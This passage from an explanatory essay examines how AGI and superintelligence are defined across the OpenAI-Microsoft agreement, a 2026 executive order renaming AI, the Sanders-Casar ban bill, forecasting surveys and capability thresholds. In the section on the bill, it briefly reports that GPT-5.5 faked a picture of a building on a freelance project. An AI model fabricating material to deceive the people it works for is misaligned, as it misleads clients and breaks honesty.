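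An invented example shows the advantage of a fixed date. Suppose a set of rights is worth $10 billion a year for five years, but there is an even chance that a panel will end them after two. On average they are worth $35 billion, halfway between $20 billion and $50 billion. A licence for three and a half years is worth the same and avoids legal fees for arguing over what intelligence is. OpenAI said the new agreement offered greater predictability.

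In September, about four months after the clause ended, Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI had arrived. If the clause had still been in force, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel under the October 2025 agreement, and the panel would have had to settle the disagreements about GPT-6 Astra with a great deal of money at stake.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

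Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

For now, the new term means whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the statutory meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Film recommendation programs and spam filters both fit this definition, so federal agencies must call them Super Intelligence.

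The order justifies the change by the growing capabilities of the most advanced systems. Trump gave a simpler reason at the United Nations a week earlier, when he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation while many Americans blame it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The new name is equally flattering to every system, so nobody can use it to tell a superhuman system from an ordinary one.

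The order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House considers anyone still using the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't mention a punishment.

A second part of the order, which could matter more, gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities described in the order. The adviser was also to advise whether this definition should replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, so an unpublished one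 may exist.

Only Congress can change the statute. If it did, the new definition could change which products fall under every law that relies on the old one. Suppose such a law covers a bank's program for scoring loan applications. If Congress wrote the order's description of systems that "unlock new forms of creativity" into the definition, the law would probably no longer cover the bank's program, even though nobody had meant to exempt banks.

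### The Sanders-Casar ban

On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. They had announced it earlier that month, and their two descriptions of what it would ban differ noticeably.

Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

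| Source of the wording | Required level | Required range | Would a system equal to the median person at most tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September summary | Match or exceed people | A broad range of domains or tasks | Yes |
| Press release of 23 September | Exceed people | Most domains | Not if "people" means the median person |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Greatly exceed people | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
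| Executive Order 14434 | None | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes, and so would a spam filter |

The early summary would work well as a definition of AGI, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI. The wording about easy modification extends the ban further, because a better harness can greatly improve a model, as Nvidia's did for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. A company could therefore break the law by owning a model that needed only extra software to match people.

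The later wording raises the standard but still leaves unclear which people a system must exceed and how to count domains. These gaps matter more here than in a philosophy paper because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so an engineer would need to know both before starting a training run.

Both descriptions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. This part of the definition requires no comparison with people, but nobody can safely run the decisive test for that capability. It could include a narrow program that designs pathogens and exclude a brilliant mathematician's assistant. It is also closer to what worries Sanders, who told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles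 Times, 2026).

The bill covers much more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include systems' ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

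Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

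On the wording that Reason quotes, the objection is correct. The sponsors may not mind, because Casar said the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to replace people in developing new AI. But he also said it would not pause all AI systems, and the item about deception could cover many of them. GPT-5.5 arguably showed a capacity to deceive when it faked a picture of a building on a freelance project. If the bill passed in this form, the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter, since a developer would normally violate the rule on precursors first.

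The temporary pause on advanced AI has a simpler trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sarma and colleagues note that officials may find computing power easier to observe than ability, but they call such limits crude because the same amount of compute doesn't always produce the same ability and companies can design systems to stay just below the limit. A fixed limit also becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If the operations needed fall to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in two years a training run just under the limit could produce a system that would need almost 9 × 10^25 operations today.

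Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times said they were unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto the bill. He told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", although he seemed to mean AI in general.

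Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This target is narrower, but it would also need a definition. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once without defining it.

An earlier Senate bill depended less on getting the definition right first. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence about what to regulate. One reason given in the text on Congress.wiki is that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A loose definition is less of a problem for a testing requirement than for a ban, because a company covered by mistake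 loses some time and money but may still be able to sell its product.

### How wording moves a forecast

Forecasters' definitions have no legal force, but they can change a predicted date by decades. The table's figures come from the review by Sarma and colleagues. Each survey date is the date by which the median respondent gave the event a 50% chance of having happened.

| Event | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
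|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task (surveys of AI researchers) | 2060, made in 2022 | 2047, made in 2023 |
| Full automation of labour (the same surveys) | 2164, made in 2022 | 2116, made in 2023 |
| AGI, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it | About 2070, made in 2020 | About 2033, made in early 2026 |
| AGI, from a model that compares available compute with the brain's | About 2050, made in 2020 | About 2030, using newer data |

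The 69-year gap between the two answers in the 2023 survey is hard to justify. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which would take longer. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The wording probably caused much of the gap. "Tasks" may make people think of writing an essay or reading a scan, while "occupations" may remind them of surgeons and plumbers.

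Even when the definition stays the same, asking differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date is therefore best treated as researchers' answer to a particular question in 2023. It is also old for this field, since the respondents had seen nothing later than the first year of ChatGPT.

Using a different name for AGI hasn't prevented the confusion. The surveys call their first event "high-level machine intelligence". Sarma and colleagues define that term in one place as outperforming people at every task, and in another as the far lower standard of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

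A forecasting site needs a question that somebody can eventually mark as answered. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic parts
- average at least 90% on exam questions from a wide range of subjects, with at least 75% in each
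- solve at least 90% of a set of programming-interview problems at the first attempt

The question was still open in early 2026, when the median forecast was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues regard Metaculus's criteria as a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and suspect that such narrow targets make prediction sites' dates too early. The criteria do omit a lot, including learning over several months and running a long project. But the model car makes them stricter in one respect, because a system that could do every office job would not resolve the question if it couldn't assemble the car.

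Some forecasts that seem to conflict are predictions of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. The delay may be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

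Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Experts can disagree widely even about a fairly precise event. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

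The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, 14 years before that deadline. A strict judge might still ask whether a proof that a mathematician helped to guide counts as a solution by AI. But that question is much narrower than whether AGI has arrived, and the people who run a survey can settle it in advance by adding a sentence to the survey.

### Replacing the word or keeping it

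The definition can also affect what people recommend. In wargames about AGI in 2024, participants proposed very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The simplest remedy is to define AGI separately for each use. Sarma and colleagues do this by choosing one meaning for their review and noting when a forecast uses another. They also recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should take effect as soon as a dangerous capability exists, even if only the developer has access to it, whereas policies on jobs and education can wait for signs of change in the economy.

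Defining a term for a particular purpose works best when the people bound by the definition helped to write it and can change it later, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. It is less reliable in public. A forecaster may list four exact criteria, but readers who see only the headline "AGI by 2033" will supply their own idea of AGI. A definition written for a particular purpose can also be a poor one, as in the executive order.

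A second approach replaces AGI with thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that require stronger precautions when a model gains certain dangerous abilities. One of the abilities in Anthropic's framework is doing AI research autonomously. The main argument for this approach is that a system could help someone make a biological weapon long before it was an AGI under any definition.

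On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Arnold & Porter, the commitments include monitoring models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company can do that without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent.

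A capability threshold needs an agreed test for whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of researchers' time at a laboratory, and AI now does 90% of the coding but nothing else. AI has automated 36% of the work if we measure the time people used to spend on it, but the figure could be close to 100% if we measure the share of projects in which AI does most of the coding. The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill have the same weakness, because nobody can say exactly when a system "greatly" accelerates research.

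Others would stop treating AGI as a goal or a milestone. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the shared label creates an illusion of agreement among researchers who want different things. It recommends more specific and more varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argue that no level of capability will lead to sudden economic change, because organisations take time to adapt. An announcement that AGI has arrived would therefore give businesses and governments very little guidance on what to do next.

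Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest for the economy, where the history of electricity supports it. It is weaker for safety, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. The argument also depends on adoption remaining slow, but Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could speed up their own deployment.

There are still good reasons to keep the word. A general system could have quite different effects from several narrow ones. Translators can move to other work if a program takes over translation, but if one system can learn any office job about as fast as a person can, the jobs they would move to are also at risk. A list of capability thresholds could miss this because it treats each ability separately. It also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include, and a general system may be dangerous or useful in other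 ways.

Abandoning the term might not achieve much either. If researchers dropped it, companies would probably still announce AGI, and the public would hear fewer people ask what the companies meant. A replacement would probably soon acquire several meanings too, as "high-level machine intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" did.

An education ministry can plan for machines that learn any office job without deciding whether GPT-6 Astra already counts as an AGI. People who draft contracts or criminal laws can't leave that kind of question open, but they can usually avoid the term "AGI" by specifying either a date or a particular ability, along with how it will be tested and who will judge the result.
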